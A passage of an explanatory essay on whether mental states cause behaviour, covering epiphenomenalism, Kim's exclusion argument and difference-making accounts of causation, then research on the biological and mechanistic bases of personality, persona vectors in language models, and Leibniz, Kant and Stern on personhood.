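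James's best argument concerns pleasure and pain. Burns, starvation and suffocation feel bad, while eating when hungry and resting when tired feel good. The philosopher Herbert Spencer had explained this by natural selection, since an animal that enjoyed suffocating would put its head under water and die within minutes. James pointed out that this explanation works only if the enjoyment affects what the animal does. If feelings do nothing, animals would have behaved exactly as they do now even if burns were delightful and breathing agonising, and it would be a coincidence that harmful things feel bad and beneficial things feel good.

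The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* (1999) sets out a reply. Brains have sensory systems, which produce feelings, and a reward system, which makes an animal repeat some acts and avoid others. "Pleasure" is whatever the reward system produces in consciousness when it promotes repetition. Because the reward system affects behaviour, natural selection can match it to useful acts, and pleasure then accompanies those acts.

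This explains why useful acts share a feeling, but not why that feeling is pleasant. If the reward system had produced what we now call agony, we would have to call it pleasure under the definition.

James's argument is also a problem for dualists who think that experiences affect the brain. They need a law of nature by which pleasure makes animals approach things. If pleasure had driven animals away instead, natural selection would have attached it to poisons and fires. In *James's Evolutionary Argument*, William Robinson, who defends epiphenomenalism, discusses the point that natural selection cannot explain why such laws are as they are. He concludes that rival views may be no better off. But functionalists do not need a law that happens to link pleasure with approach if part of what makes a state pleasure is that it encourages an animal to go on with what it is doing.

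### The polar bear's coat

In *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982), the Australian philosopher Frank Jackson defended a narrower claim than Huxley's. He allowed that mental states may have effects, but held that their felt qualities make no difference to the physical world.

Jackson argued that the hurtfulness of pain might not make us cry out, even though it seems obvious that it does. One event in the brain might produce both the hurt and the cry. He compared this to a western in which Lee Marvin's fist swings across the screen and John Wayne's head jerks back. The projector produces both images, and neither affects the other.

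Jackson used the example of polar bears to answer the objection that evolution would not have produced something useless. A polar bear's thick coat keeps it warm, but the coat's weight slows it down. Natural selection favoured the warmth, and the weight came with it. Qualia might likewise have come with brain processes that help us to survive.

The bear's coat answers the objection by showing that not everything that evolves has to be useful. But the coat's weight is a side effect rather than an epiphenomenon, because it slows the bear down, while Jackson's qualia have no physical effects. The example also doesn't help with James's argument. Thick fur has to weigh something, but nothing in Jackson's account explains why suffocation has to feel bad.

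Jackson believed in such qualia because of a thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who has lived in a black-and-white room and learned every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves and sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like, which would mean that some facts are not physical.

Jackson later changed his mind. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he observes that Mary's new knowledge has purely physical causes. He suggests, as a rough rule, that our opinions should not go beyond what the best theory of their causes requires. If nothing non-physical helped to cause Mary's opinion about red, the opinion gives her no reason to believe in anything non-physical.

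The same thought led Jackson to reconsider an argument about other people's minds. In 1982 he had said that someone's behaviour could be evidence of their qualia because the same brain events cause both, just as a football result in *The Times* is evidence that *The Telegraph* has printed it too, although neither paper copies the other. But we know that newspapers report the same matches only because we have read newspapers, and epiphenomenal qualia have never affected anyone in that way. Jackson came to accept physicalism, writing in *Mind and Illusion*, "I have capitulated".

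### Why people say they are in pain

Jackson's change of mind reflects a wider difficulty, the problem of phenomenal judgement. When someone with a bad burn says, "I am in terrible pain," the movements of their tongue and lips have physical causes in the brain. If pain is an epiphenomenon, it is not among those causes, and the person would have said the same thing without it. On this view, a being with no experience could also write every existing book about consciousness, word for word.

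If our pains have no influence on what we believe about them, it is unclear how we could know that we have any. Epiphenomenalists would then have no grounds for believing their own theory. The Stanford entry calls this the most powerful reason for rejecting epiphenomenalism.

Epiphenomenalists can answer that knowledge needs only a reliable connection. The brain event that leads to the words also produces the pain, so under normal conditions nobody says the words without being in pain. Chalmers answers that we are directly acquainted with our experiences. In his view, an experience is part of the belief about it and justifies the belief without causing it.

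Even if these answers show how a person could *know* that they are in pain, they don't explain why the person *says* so. A full explanation of what the person says would still leave out the pain, and the statement would be true only by luck.

The philosopher Michael Pauen has also questioned the reliable connection. It depends on laws that link brain events to experiences, and for an epiphenomenalist those laws are independent of the laws of physics. To check whether they hold, we would have to compare our present experiences with past ones. But our memories are in the brain, which on this view past experiences never affected, so we would seem to remember the same things whether or not the laws had held.

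The problem also affects Chalmers's replacement argument, which relies on the assumption that rational people generally judge their own experiences correctly. This accuracy is easy to explain if experience influences judgement, but needs a different explanation if it does not.

### Kim's exclusion argument

Huxley accepted that consciousness has no effects. Kim argues that *non-reductive physicalists* are committed to the same conclusion, although they don't want it. They hold that mental states depend entirely on physical ones but are not identical with them. Many philosophers hold this view because of multiple realisability.

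This dependence is called *supervenience*: a person's physical state determines their mental state. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* compares it to a dot-matrix printout of the Mona Lisa, where putting the dots on the page is enough to produce the picture.

Kim (2005), in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough*, gives the argument in abstract form. Applied to a thirsty person reaching for a glass, it runs as follows:

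1. Suppose that the person's thirst causes their hand to move.
2. The thirst supervenes on a brain state, which guarantees that the person is thirsty.
3. Any physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. For the hand's movement, that cause is the brain state.
4. The thirst is not identical with the brain state.
5. An event cannot have more than one sufficient cause at a time, unless it is *overdetermined*, as when a dropped match and a bolt of lightning each set fire to the same house.
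6. The movement is not overdetermined, because the thirst and the brain state are not independent of each other as the match and the lightning are.
7. So the thirst does not cause the movement, which contradicts the first step.

Kim extends the argument to cases in which one mental state seems to cause another. On his account, thirst can remind someone of a nearby café only by causing the brain state on which the memory supervenes. The same argument then rules out the thirst as a cause of that brain state.

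Kim's solution is to deny step 4. If thirst in human beings *is* a certain brain state, the movement has one cause with two names. Mendola (2022), in *Property Identity and the Supervenience Argument*, states the conclusion that physicalists can allow mental properties to have effects only if those properties are identical with physical ones. The drawback, which Kim illustrated with jade, is that thirst in other species may then be a different kind of state.

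The weak point is the combination of steps 5 and 6. There is no coincidence if the brain state guarantees the thirst, whereas it would be an extraordinary coincidence if everything we did had two independent causes, like the match and the lightning. The guarantee stops this from being a case of overdetermination, but it also removes the main reason to think that the two causes compete. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri argue in *The "Supervenience Argument"* that Kim also relies on an unstated assumption about when two events count as the same event, and that this assumption may rule out non-reductive physicalism by itself.

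The argument may also rule out too many causes. Block (2003), in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, asks whether it would leave causes only at the level of fundamental physics. A neuron's firing supervenes on what its molecules do, which supervenes on what smaller particles do, so by the same reasoning neurons would cause nothing either. Kim can reply that a neuron's firing just is something its molecules do, so there is no second cause to exclude. But different molecules could presumably make a neuron fire. If that does not stop firing from being identical to something molecules do, it is unclear why the same kind of variation should stop thirst from being identical to a physical state.

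### A pigeon that pecks at red

In 1992 the philosopher Stephen Yablo gave a different account of how mental and physical causes are related. His example is a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and nothing else. It pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's being scarlet was enough to make the pigeon peck, since anything scarlet is red. By Kim's reasoning, the triangle's being red would then play no part in causing the peck. But the pigeon would have pecked at a crimson triangle too, so "because it was red" seems the better explanation.

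Yablo explains this by saying that a cause should be *proportional* to its effect, meaning that it should include everything the effect required and as little else as possible. "Scarlet" is too specific, because the pigeon did not need that shade, and "coloured" is too general, because the pigeon would have ignored a green triangle, but "red" is proportional. Yablo thinks that a mental state is related to its realiser as red is to scarlet. The exact pattern of firing in a thirsty person's brain includes thousands of details that made no difference to the hand's movement and that are not part of thirst itself.

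The comparison with colours is not perfect. Scarlet and crimson are different ways of being red that differ in colour, whereas two brain states that realise thirst need not differ in anything to do with thirst. One might involve a few more active neurons than the other and feel just the same. The example of red and scarlet still shows that a general cause and a specific one can be compatible.

A follower of Kim can also say that proportionality only determines which cause we should mention. On this view, someone explaining the peck should say "red", but the particular light from the scarlet surface is what set off the cells in the pigeon's eye. Answering this objection requires an account of what causes are.

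### Causes as difference-makers

List and Menzies (2008), in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, start from the idea that a cause makes a difference to its effect. One thing is a difference-maker for another if two conditions hold:

- if the first were present, the second would be present;
- if the first were absent, the second would be absent.

Applying the test means considering situations as much like the actual one as possible. Suppose the memory circuit in the circuit version of the drinks machine registers payment at any voltage above 4, and after a coin goes in, the voltage happens to be 4.97. Someone presses the button and a can drops. Each candidate in the table was enough for the can to drop, so the test's result depends on what would have happened without it.

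| Candidate cause | What would have happened without it | Difference-maker? |
|---|---|---|
| A voltage of exactly 4.97 | The voltage would have been slightly different, and the can would have dropped | No |
| A voltage above 4 | No can | Yes |
| The paid state | No can | Yes |

The paid state causes the can to drop and the exact voltage that realised it does not, which reverses Kim's result. A person's thirst could pass the same test, because if their neurons had fired in a slightly different pattern, they would have been just as thirsty and would still have reached for the glass. List and Menzies conclude that whether a lower-level cause excludes a higher-level one depends on the facts of the case, and that the exclusion principle is not true in general.

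But a voltage above 4 is also a physical state, and it passes the test too. A defender of Kim can say that this broader state is the real realiser, and that in this machine it is identical with the paid state. The paid state could be a difference-maker without the high voltage being one only if the machine had another way of registering payment. An engineer might, for example, add a lever that drops into place whenever the memory circuit fails to register a coin. If the voltage had then been low, the lever would have registered the payment and the can would still have dropped, so only the paid state would make the difference.

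Multiple realisability therefore matters here only if the other realisers are available in the same system. How an octopus realises thirst has no bearing on why a person reached for a glass. It matters much more whether that person's brain could easily have realised the thirst differently. The exact pattern of firing almost certainly could have varied, but some broader kind of neural state may be present whenever the person is thirsty. This is the dispute about grain again, which List and Menzies' account does not settle.

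Kim's main objection, in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough*, is that making a difference is not enough for causation, because a cause has to *produce* its effect. The Stanford entry illustrates this with a barometer. If the barometer had not fallen, there might well have been no storm, but barometers do not cause storms. List and Menzies can answer that a test for making a difference should hold the weather fixed and change only the barometer, in which case the storm still comes. But if a thirsty person's brain state guarantees the thirst, nobody can hold that brain state fixed and remove the thirst. Kim's defenders can therefore still say that the brain state alone produces the effect.

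Kim also argues that human agency requires production, because our decisions must bring about our actions and not merely accompany them. *Kim's dilemma* replies that nerve signals do not produce movement in this sense. In a resting muscle, a protein stops the filaments from pulling on one another. A nerve signal leads to a release of calcium, which moves the protein out of the way. The signal removes an obstacle but does not supply the pull. If only production counts as causation, then nerve signals do not cause our movements either, which hardly anyone would accept.

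For this reason, the difference-making account is more convincing, though it counts a great many things as causes. Kroedel (2019), in *Mental Causation by Counterfactual Dependence*, finds that the account applies straightforwardly if non-reductive physicalism is true, but also yields some higher-level causes that might seem problematic.

### When experience is something extra

A vending machine's paid state consists entirely of parts of its mechanism, and whether pressing the button yields a can depends on that state. A mental state could be similar. If a computation constitutes someone's thirst, the thirst is not made idle by the fact that an engineer could also explain each step in terms of voltages. This holds whether or not anyone designed the thirst or evolution favoured it.

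The problem is different if experience is *additional* to organisation. A dualist who accepts organisational invariance needs a law of nature to connect the two. If that law did not hold but the organisation stayed the same, then by the functionalist's own account of behaviour, everyone would go on doing and saying what they do now. Howell (2014) describes the difficulty this way: one can add felt qualities to the physical account of what causes what, but that account works without them. Appealing to difference-making doesn't help, because such experience could be absent while everything in the brain stayed the same.

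Kim never fully solved this problem. He thought that felt qualities have no functional definition, so they could not be identified with whatever in the brain plays a particular role. According to Closer to Truth's *Kim's Supervenience*, this led him to a form of property dualism, which he described as "something near enough" to physicalism.

An identity view avoids making mental states idle by-products, whether or not minds need living tissue. If pain is a functional state or, as some biological naturalists believe, a biological process in living cells, it has the effects of that state or process. Either side faces the problem only if it treats experience as something extra that the organisation or the biology produces.

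The difficulty for identity theorists is justifying their claim that mental states are physical states. In *Mind and Illusion*, Jackson compares this with the case of temperature. When physicists found that the energy of a gas's molecules explains everything temperature was supposed to explain, they concluded that temperature is molecular energy, rather than that gases have no temperature. Jackson thinks they were entitled to do so because "temperature" had always meant whatever does that explanatory job. Functionalists believe that "pain" likewise means whatever state does a certain job. Their opponents reply that a state counts as pain because of how it feels, whatever job it does.

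## What mechanistic accounts of personality have shown

A personality trait is largely a tendency to act and feel in certain ways. A sociable person, for example, seeks company and enjoys it. Much trait research uses five broad dimensions, known as the Big Five: extraversion, neuroticism (how readily someone becomes anxious, sad or angry), agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. Psychologists usually measure them with questionnaires in which people rate statements about themselves. Mechanistic accounts are meant to explain why people differ on these dimensions.

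### The role or the chemical

A drug that makes a shy person bold changes the brain's organisation as well as its chemistry, so its effect does not show that the chemical itself matters. The chemical itself would matter only if nothing else could fill its role.

Nobody has replaced a chemical with a substitute that did exactly the same job and checked whether a whole trait changed. Some drug studies come fairly close, because they show what happens when different substances act on the same system. Brain injuries are less useful, since an injury removes both the tissue and its role. Recovery can be more informative, because the lost tissue does not come back and other tissue may take over its role.

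### What happened to Phineas Gage

In September 1848 an explosion in Vermont drove an iron rod through the head of Phineas Gage, a 25-year-old railway foreman, and destroyed part of his left frontal lobe. He survived, but his doctor, John Harlow, wrote that Gage became "fitful, irreverent" and impatient with advice, and that friends said he was "no longer Gage". *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M* notes that nobody ever assessed his psychology in detail.

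Schleim (2022), in *Neuroscience Education Begins With Good Science*, compares this story with the historical evidence. Harlow compiled his detailed account about 20 years after the accident and eight years after Gage's death. The surgeon Henry Bigelow, who spent about two months with Gage roughly a year after the accident, declared him fully recovered in body and mind. Both men may have seen what they expected to see. Harlow was inclined towards phrenology, which assigned each trait to its own part of the brain, and Bigelow opposed the idea that functions have fixed locations.

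Gage later drove a stagecoach in Chile, which meant keeping to a timetable, caring for horses and dealing with passengers. A doctor who knew him in South America reported "no impairment whatever of his mental faculties". The historian Malcolm Macmillan, who found much of this evidence, and a colleague suggest that the strict routine helped Gage recover.

Scientific articles about Gage often leave out his recovery. Of the 25 that Schleim assessed, 23 described a change of personality and 13 described behaviour like a psychopath's, but only four mentioned the recovery. Just one considered another explanation for his conduct, such as the way people reacted to his disfigured face. Gage had also been through a severe infection and a coma, and his former employers refused to take him back.

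The injury probably changed how Gage behaved, at least for a time. If he later recovered, either other parts of his brain took over some of what the lost tissue had done, or his new surroundings made up for the loss. Takeover by other parts of the brain would be a small example of different tissue filling the same role, but the records are too poor to show whether it happened.

### Losing empathy and losing memory

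Patients with frontotemporal dementia provide better evidence, because researchers can test them and scan their brains. In the behavioural form of the disease, the frontal and temporal lobes waste away, and conduct often changes before memory does. *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases*, a 2026 review, found that these patients show less empathy and judge actions mainly by their results, often treating accidental harm as intentional and failed attempts to hurt someone as permissible. Reduced concern for others was associated with loss of tissue in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, and in the amygdala, deep in the brain.

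These results link moral traits to particular circuits more securely than Gage's case does. But the disease destroys both the cells and their functions, so the results cannot show whether a substitute that performed the same functions would preserve a patient's empathy.

Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols studied how such changes look to other people. *Personal identity, possible worlds, and medical ethics* describes their online survey about imaginary cases, including a brain transplant. Participants treated moral traits as more central to who someone is than other mental capacities. In 2015 Strohminger and Nichols questioned relatives of people with degenerative diseases, including Alzheimer's disease and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which mainly attacks the nerves that control movement. Relatives were most likely to see a patient as a different person when the patient's moral character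 had changed. Memory loss had much less effect.

It is unclear how literally to take such answers. Someone who says "She's not the same person" may only mean that she has changed a great deal. *The moral self and moral duties* describes an attempt to separate the two meanings by asking what people owe to someone who has changed. According to the paper, the design could not separate them entirely. The relatives' answers are still good evidence about which traits people care about most, but the relatives were judging by how the patients behaved, so their answers are not evidence about what those traits are made of.

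### Paroxetine, placebo and talking

Neuroticism tends to fall when people recover from depression. The trait itself may change, or people may describe themselves more kindly once they feel better. Tang and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in *Personality change during depression treatment* (2009). They randomly assigned 240 adults with moderate to severe depression to three groups. One group of 120 took paroxetine, which slows the reabsorption of the chemical messenger serotonin. Another 60 people took a placebo, and 60 had cognitive therapy, which teaches people to examine and change their habits of thought.

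Depression scores among patients on placebo fell by 1.2 standard deviations, but their neuroticism scores fell by only 0.18, so mood can improve a great deal while neuroticism changes little. Among patients whose depression had improved equally, neuroticism changed 6.8 times as much in those on paroxetine as in those on placebo, and extraversion changed 3.5 times as much.

A later analysis, *Specific Pharmacological Effects of Paroxetine Comprise Psychological but Not Somatic Symptoms*, found that paroxetine still reduced neuroticism more than placebo did after adjusting for changes in several psychological symptoms of depression and anxiety. *Effect of Chronic Escitalopram versus Placebo on Personality Traits* tested a similar drug in healthy people whose close relatives had suffered from depression, and found no major direct effect on neuroticism. However, none of the participants had high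 neuroticism to begin with, so there was little room for it to fall.

If paroxetine does lower neuroticism directly, the trait depends on something that serotonin does, but other treatments can change it too. In the 2009 trial, cognitive therapy also changed personality more than placebo, although its advantage on neuroticism was no longer clear after the researchers adjusted for improvement in depression. *Personality change in a trial of psilocybin therapy v. escitalopram treatment* compares escitalopram with psilocybin, the drug in hallucinogenic mushrooms. Six weeks after the trial began, neuroticism had fallen by an estimated 0.38 in the escitalopram group and 0.63 in the psilocybin therapy group. These figures compare each group with its own starting point, so they include any change that would have happened anyway.

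Similar changes in a score don't prove that two treatments did the same thing. A fall in neuroticism predicted a lower risk of relapse in patients who had responded to paroxetine, but not in those who had responded to therapy. The same change in score may therefore reflect different changes in how a mind is organised. Psilocybin acts on serotonin receptors, so its route is not entirely separate from paroxetine's. These trials count against the idea that only one molecule can shift neuroticism, but they don't show how wide the range of possible substitutes is.

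### A stand-in for dopamine

Parkinson's disease gradually destroys neurons that produce dopamine, and patients lose control over their movements. Many take *dopamine agonists*, drugs that activate the same receptors as dopamine. These drugs are a main treatment for the disease, but researchers have linked them to compulsive gambling, shopping, eating and sexual behaviour (Varandas Rodrigues and Pereira, 2026, *Impulse control disorder in Parkinson's disease*).

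Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, examined 470 patients in Luxembourg. Of the 253 who took agonists, 15.4 per cent showed signs of an impulse-control disorder, compared with 6.9 per cent of the 217 who did not. Sex and other medicines did not explain the difference, and age at diagnosis had only a minor influence. Among 156 patients followed for two years, the problem became more common in those who took agonists.

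Doctors chose who received agonists, so the patients who took them may already have differed from the others. Two further findings make the drugs a likely cause. *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson’s disease with impulse control disorders*, a Spanish study of 613 patients and 179 people without the disease, found that the risk rose with the dose. *The Parkinson’s Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, found that most of the behaviours were more common in current users than in former users.

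The Spanish patients with these disorders were also more likely to have been impulsive before they became ill. The drug leads to gambling in people who already have certain tendencies, and most patients who take it never develop a disorder.

These cases come closest to the test of replacing one chemical with another, although they involve specific disorders rather than ordinary differences in personality. An agonist is a different molecule that does enough of dopamine's job to help people move, but not all of it. For example, neurons release dopamine in response to events, whereas a tablet acts on the receptors whatever is happening. This difference in function may be why impulsive behaviour increases, in which case a closer imitation of dopamine might avoid it. The substitutes available so far still have to fit receptors made of living tissue, so they are far from a test of replacing a brain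 with silicon.

### Why scans predict so little

Besides studying the effects of drugs and brain injuries, researchers can scan many people and look for brain features that vary with a trait. Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, tested how reliable such studies are, using three datasets covering about 50,000 people in total. Their main results concern cognitive ability and symptoms of mental illness, not the Big Five.

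In 3,928 children whose scans met a strict standard, the researchers compared the thickness of the cortex and the connections between brain regions with scores on these measures. A correlation runs from 0, for no linear relationship, to 1 or −1, for a perfect one. The median correlation, ignoring the sign, was 0.01. Only the strongest 1 per cent exceeded 0.06, and a correlation of 0.06 accounts for less than half of one per cent of the variation between people. The largest correlation that was replicated in a second group was 0.16.

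The typical study scanned about 25 people. With a group that small, chance alone can shift a correlation by 0.5 in either direction, so two groups can give opposite results. Since journals are more likely to publish striking findings, the published correlations were often the ones that chance had inflated most. Marek and colleagues calculated that, with strict correction for the number of comparisons, a study would need about 9,500 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting correlations just above 0.06.

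In *Bias in data-driven replicability analysis of univariate brain-wide association studies*, Burns, Fracasso and Rousselet (2025) question estimates that researchers obtain by repeatedly sampling one large dataset. If they are right, the number of people a study needs might change, but the correlations in the full dataset would be no larger.

Combining many brain features gives better predictions. The best result in Marek and colleagues' analysis was a correlation of 0.39 between predicted and actual scores on a measure of acquired knowledge. *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes* (Spisak, Bingel and Wager, 2023) argues that such methods do not always need thousands of people. *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies* (Ooi, Orban and colleagues, 2025) reports that longer scans can partly make up for a smaller sample. With 200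 people and 14-minute scans, the correlation between predicted and actual cognitive ability was 0.33. Scanning 700 people raised it to 0.45, and scanning 200 people for 58 minutes raised it to 0.40.

Personality has proved harder to predict than cognition. In *Weak and unstable prediction of personality from the structural connectome*, Rauland, Jung and colleagues (2025) tried to predict Big Five scores from maps of the brain's wiring in 426 adults, analysing the data in 3,420 ways. Most predictions had accuracies close to zero, and only a few exceeded 0.2. The same methods predicted cognitive ability markedly better, so faulty maps probably don't fully explain the poor results for personality.

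*Replication challenges in linking personality to resting-state functional connectomics* (Jajcay, Tomeček and colleagues, 2026) tested nine correlations that an earlier study of 71 people had reported between brain networks and extraversion or neuroticism. None of them appeared in the new sample of 84 people, which gave at least a 75 per cent chance of detecting each one if it was as strong as reported. The earlier study had run so many tests that about ten should have come out positive by chance. When Jajcay and colleagues used the earlier study's lenient threshold, they got a similar number of positive results, but different ones.

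The weak correlations are consistent with personality depending on the brain. Drugs and diseases observably change traits, and Marek and colleagues point out that studies of injuries and treatments find larger effects. The correlations may be weak because questionnaires are too crude or scans miss the relevant detail. Different brains may also produce the same trait in different ways, much as the simulated lobster circuits produced one rhythm with very different settings. If extraversion is like that, no single connection would predict it well, and correlations would be weak. But crude questionnaires or scans that miss detail would explain the weak correlations equally well.

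### Traits as settings of a control system

If many different brains can produce the same trait, a theory of the trait has to describe what those brains have in common. DeYoung (2014) attempts this in *Cybernetic Big Five Theory*. Cybernetics is the study of systems that pursue goals and use feedback to correct themselves. A thermostat is a simple example, and two of the same design can differ in how far the temperature must fall before the heating comes on. DeYoung proposes that personality traits come from similar settings, or *parameters*, in the mechanisms people use to pursue goals.

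The pursuit of a goal has five stages. Imagine someone who has just moved to a new town:

1. A goal becomes active, such as making friends.
2. The person selects an action, such as joining a choir.
3. They carry it out.
4. They interpret the result, including how the other singers responded.
5. They compare the result with the goal, and then try again, change their approach or give up.

Most of these processes run simultaneously, although people can usually carry out only one action at a time. Each of the Big Five traits reflects variation in mechanisms that affect several stages.

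| Trait | What the mechanisms do | Someone low in the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Explore and pursue particular rewards | Reserved |
| Neuroticism | Defend against uncertainty, threat and punishment | Unflappable |
| Openness/Intellect | Explore and make use of information | Unimaginative |
| Conscientiousness | Protect long-term or abstract goals from disruption | Unreliable |
| Agreeableness | Coordinate one's own goals with other people's | Selfish |

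DeYoung distinguishes traits from *characteristic adaptations*, the goals, interpretations and strategies that a person develops in particular circumstances. Being argumentative is a trait, while being a trial lawyer is an adaptation. Genes and experience both affect the parameters. In studies where several people rate each person, genetic differences account for about 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the Big Five, but traits still change during life.

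The theory describes organisation, and DeYoung holds that researchers can use it without specifying the biology, although any change in psychological function involves a biological change. He suggests that serotonin supports *stability*, the tendency to keep goals and plans from being disrupted, and that dopamine supports *plasticity*, the tendency to explore and form new ones. These are hypotheses about how human brains set the parameters. If another chemical turned out to support stability instead of serotonin, DeYoung could revise that hypothesis and keep the rest of the theory.

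The five stages themselves do not require neurons. But a machine with the same settings would not necessarily have a human personality, because DeYoung defines traits partly by how people respond to kinds of situation that human cultures have always contained, and assumes that the mechanisms evolved.

The evidence is strongest for extraversion. More extraverted people learn better when researchers reward them, and several studies have found that extraversion alters how people respond to drugs that affect dopamine. DeYoung acknowledges that much of the brain-scan evidence comes from small samples, and Marek and colleagues' results are a reason to discount it further.

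The theory makes an unusually specific prediction about motivation just after someone reaches a milestone. DeYoung divides extraversion into assertiveness, which reflects how strongly someone wants rewards, and enthusiasm, which mostly reflects how much they enjoy getting them. People who greatly enjoy reaching a first milestone may ease off for a while, so when researchers consider both traits together, assertiveness and enthusiasm should have opposite effects on motivation at that point. If they did not, that would be evidence against this part of the theory, although the general idea of traits as parameters could still be right.

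The general idea is harder to test because the reasoning can be circular. If the only evidence of someone's sensitivity to reward is a questionnaire that asks whether they are lively and ambitious, that sensitivity cannot explain why they are extraverted. DeYoung warns against treating questionnaire scores as measurements of the underlying processes. A better test would estimate each person's sensitivity from how they learn in an experiment, repeat the measurement months later, and check whether it predicted their extraversion in daily life. Researchers would then have to alter the sensitivity and find that extraversion changed with it.

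Researchers could test whether the parameter or the chemical matters by using two different drugs to change the same parameter by the same amount. If the trait changed equally with both drugs, that would favour an explanation in terms of organisation. If it changed unequally, the theory would have left something out, which might be the chemical itself or some other effect of the drugs.

Such experiments need a more exact theory. DeYoung says what each mechanism does but gives no equations for calculating a person's behaviour. According to *Embodied Cognition and the Structure of Personality*, he and Adam Safron have since combined the theory with the free energy principle, which Seth uses to connect perception with staying alive. *Integrating Cybernetic Big Five Theory with the free energy principle* presents the combination as a way to model personalities as complex systems. Such a model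 could make the predictions more precise, and so easier to refute.

### Personality without a brain

Researchers can already find and adjust something like a trait in a system with no brain chemistry. A *language model* is a program that learns from large amounts of text and produces new text. While it works, its internal activity at each step consists of long lists of numbers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a method for finding *persona vectors*, directions in this activity that correspond to traits. It begins with a description of a trait in ordinary words, such as a tendency to flatter people, and an automated procedure does the rest:

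1. The model produces some responses that show the trait and others that do not.
2. The procedure records the model's internal activity during each response.
3. It averages the activity separately for the two groups and subtracts one average from the other.

The difference is the persona vector, *v*. To change the trait, an engineer adds a multiple of the vector to the activity *h* while the model is running:

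*new activity = h + αv*

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one suppresses it, so the engineer does not have to retrain the model. Engineers can also monitor a trait by measuring how far the model's activity points in the vector's direction. This is useful because further training sometimes changes a model's character in unintended ways, and a negative α may correct the change. Other researchers have since found ten vectors for the Big Five, one for each end of each dimension, and combined them to control several traits at once.

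*Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, a 2026 study, measured models' personalities with a 44-item questionnaire designed for people. Each model rated every statement from 1 to 5, and the researchers repeated the measurement 20 times because the answers vary. The scores describe a pattern in what a model writes, so "trait" means less here than it does for a person, whose extraversion also includes what they enjoy and how they spend their time over many years.

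No brain experiment has managed to change the material while keeping the organisation constant, but a version of this test is possible with persona vectors. If an engineer copies a model to a different make of chip, its numbers and pattern of responses stay practically the same, so the trait survives. This is weak evidence about brains, because engineers design digital hardware so that its material will not affect the result, and brains may not work that way.

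The method also cannot show whether a model has the feelings that usually accompany a trait such as anxiety in people. A vector for anxiety is a difference between two sets of recorded numbers, and adding it makes a model's answers more anxious. Computational functionalists and biological naturalists can agree on that and still disagree about whether any machine could feel anxiety.

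## The objection that a person is not a thing made of parts

A drug can lower someone's neuroticism, and an engineer can make a language model more sociable. Some philosophers and psychologists could accept all such findings and still say that the findings leave out the person. In their view, we can explain things by their parts, but a person is not a thing. This objection applies to brains as much as to computers.

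### Inside Leibniz's mill

The best-known version of this objection is in section 17 of the *Monadology*, which the German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz began in 1714. He imagines a machine whose structure makes it think, feel and perceive. If it grew, keeping its proportions, until we could walk into it as we walk into a mill, we would find parts that push one another, but nothing that explains a perception. Leibniz concludes that perception belongs to a simple substance, one without parts.

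For Leibniz, perception is the representation of many things in something that is one, and it need not be conscious. Crane therefore advises, in *Leibniz and the Problem of Consciousness*, against reading the mill as an early version of the modern puzzle about how matter gives rise to experience. Leibniz was arguing most immediately against the idea that something with parts could perceive.

Leibniz had already used the example against a view close to functionalism. Duncan's *Leibniz's Mill Arguments Against Materialism* discusses a 1702 letter in which Leibniz describes the opinion of the freethinker John Toland. As Leibniz understood him, Toland believed that "a certain organization" of matter can produce thought, and that thought ceases when the organisation breaks down.

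### Kant's turnspit

Immanuel Kant used "personality" to mean personhood, which he described as freedom and independence from the mechanism of nature, together with the ability to live by laws that one's own reason provides. In *The Critique of Practical Reason*, he uses "the mechanism of nature" to mean the necessity with which later events follow from earlier ones. If a theft was the inevitable result of earlier causes, those causes were no longer in the thief's power when he acted.

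It makes no difference to Kant whether the causes were inside the thief, or even whether they were his own ideas. A clock also moves its hands without anyone pushing them. A will that was free only in that sense would have the freedom of a turnspit, a device that turns roasting meat by itself once wound up.

This criticism also applies to Leibniz's simple soul. If each of its ideas follows inevitably from the one before, the soul is no freer than a turnspit, even though it has no parts. Kant's own solution was that a person has two aspects. As we appear in time, our actions follow from the past, but as we are in ourselves, outside time, we are free. He admitted that we cannot understand how such freedom is possible, but thought morality requires us to assume it.

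### Stern's mosaic

The German psychologist William Stern (1871–1938) based his system, critical personalism, on the difference between persons and things. In definitions published in 1906 and quoted in Lamiell's *Ursprungsmythos* (2006), Stern describes a person as having many parts but forming a real unity, with its own character and worth, whose many functions combine in unified activity directed at goals. A thing also has many parts and functions but lacks this unity and activity. In a column for The Hoya, a student newspaper at Georgetown University, Lamiell adds that persons can actively value things, whereas things can only have value for someone.

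Stern helped found the scientific study of individual differences, from which modern trait research descends, and introduced the intelligence quotient. He also became a critic of the field. He pointed out in 1911 that researchers who study how a trait varies across a population are interested in individuals only as carriers of the trait. In the same year, the American psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed describing each person by how much they have of a limited number of traits that everyone shares. Lamiell explains that this approach makes any two people with the same scores interchangeable.

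Stern thought this turned persons into things. He wrote in 1929 that a human being is not a mosaic, and that nobody can form a picture of a person by laying test results side by side. He reminded companies testing job applicants that a number may express everything they need to know about a machine, but not about a person, for whom work is a large part of life.

Stern's complaint went beyond psychology. In a 1906 chapter on impersonalism, translated in 2021, he traces how scientists came to see the world as a system without purposes. He groups theories of moving atoms with theories of energy because both deny that a purpose can be a cause.

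### Bowne and the Vatican

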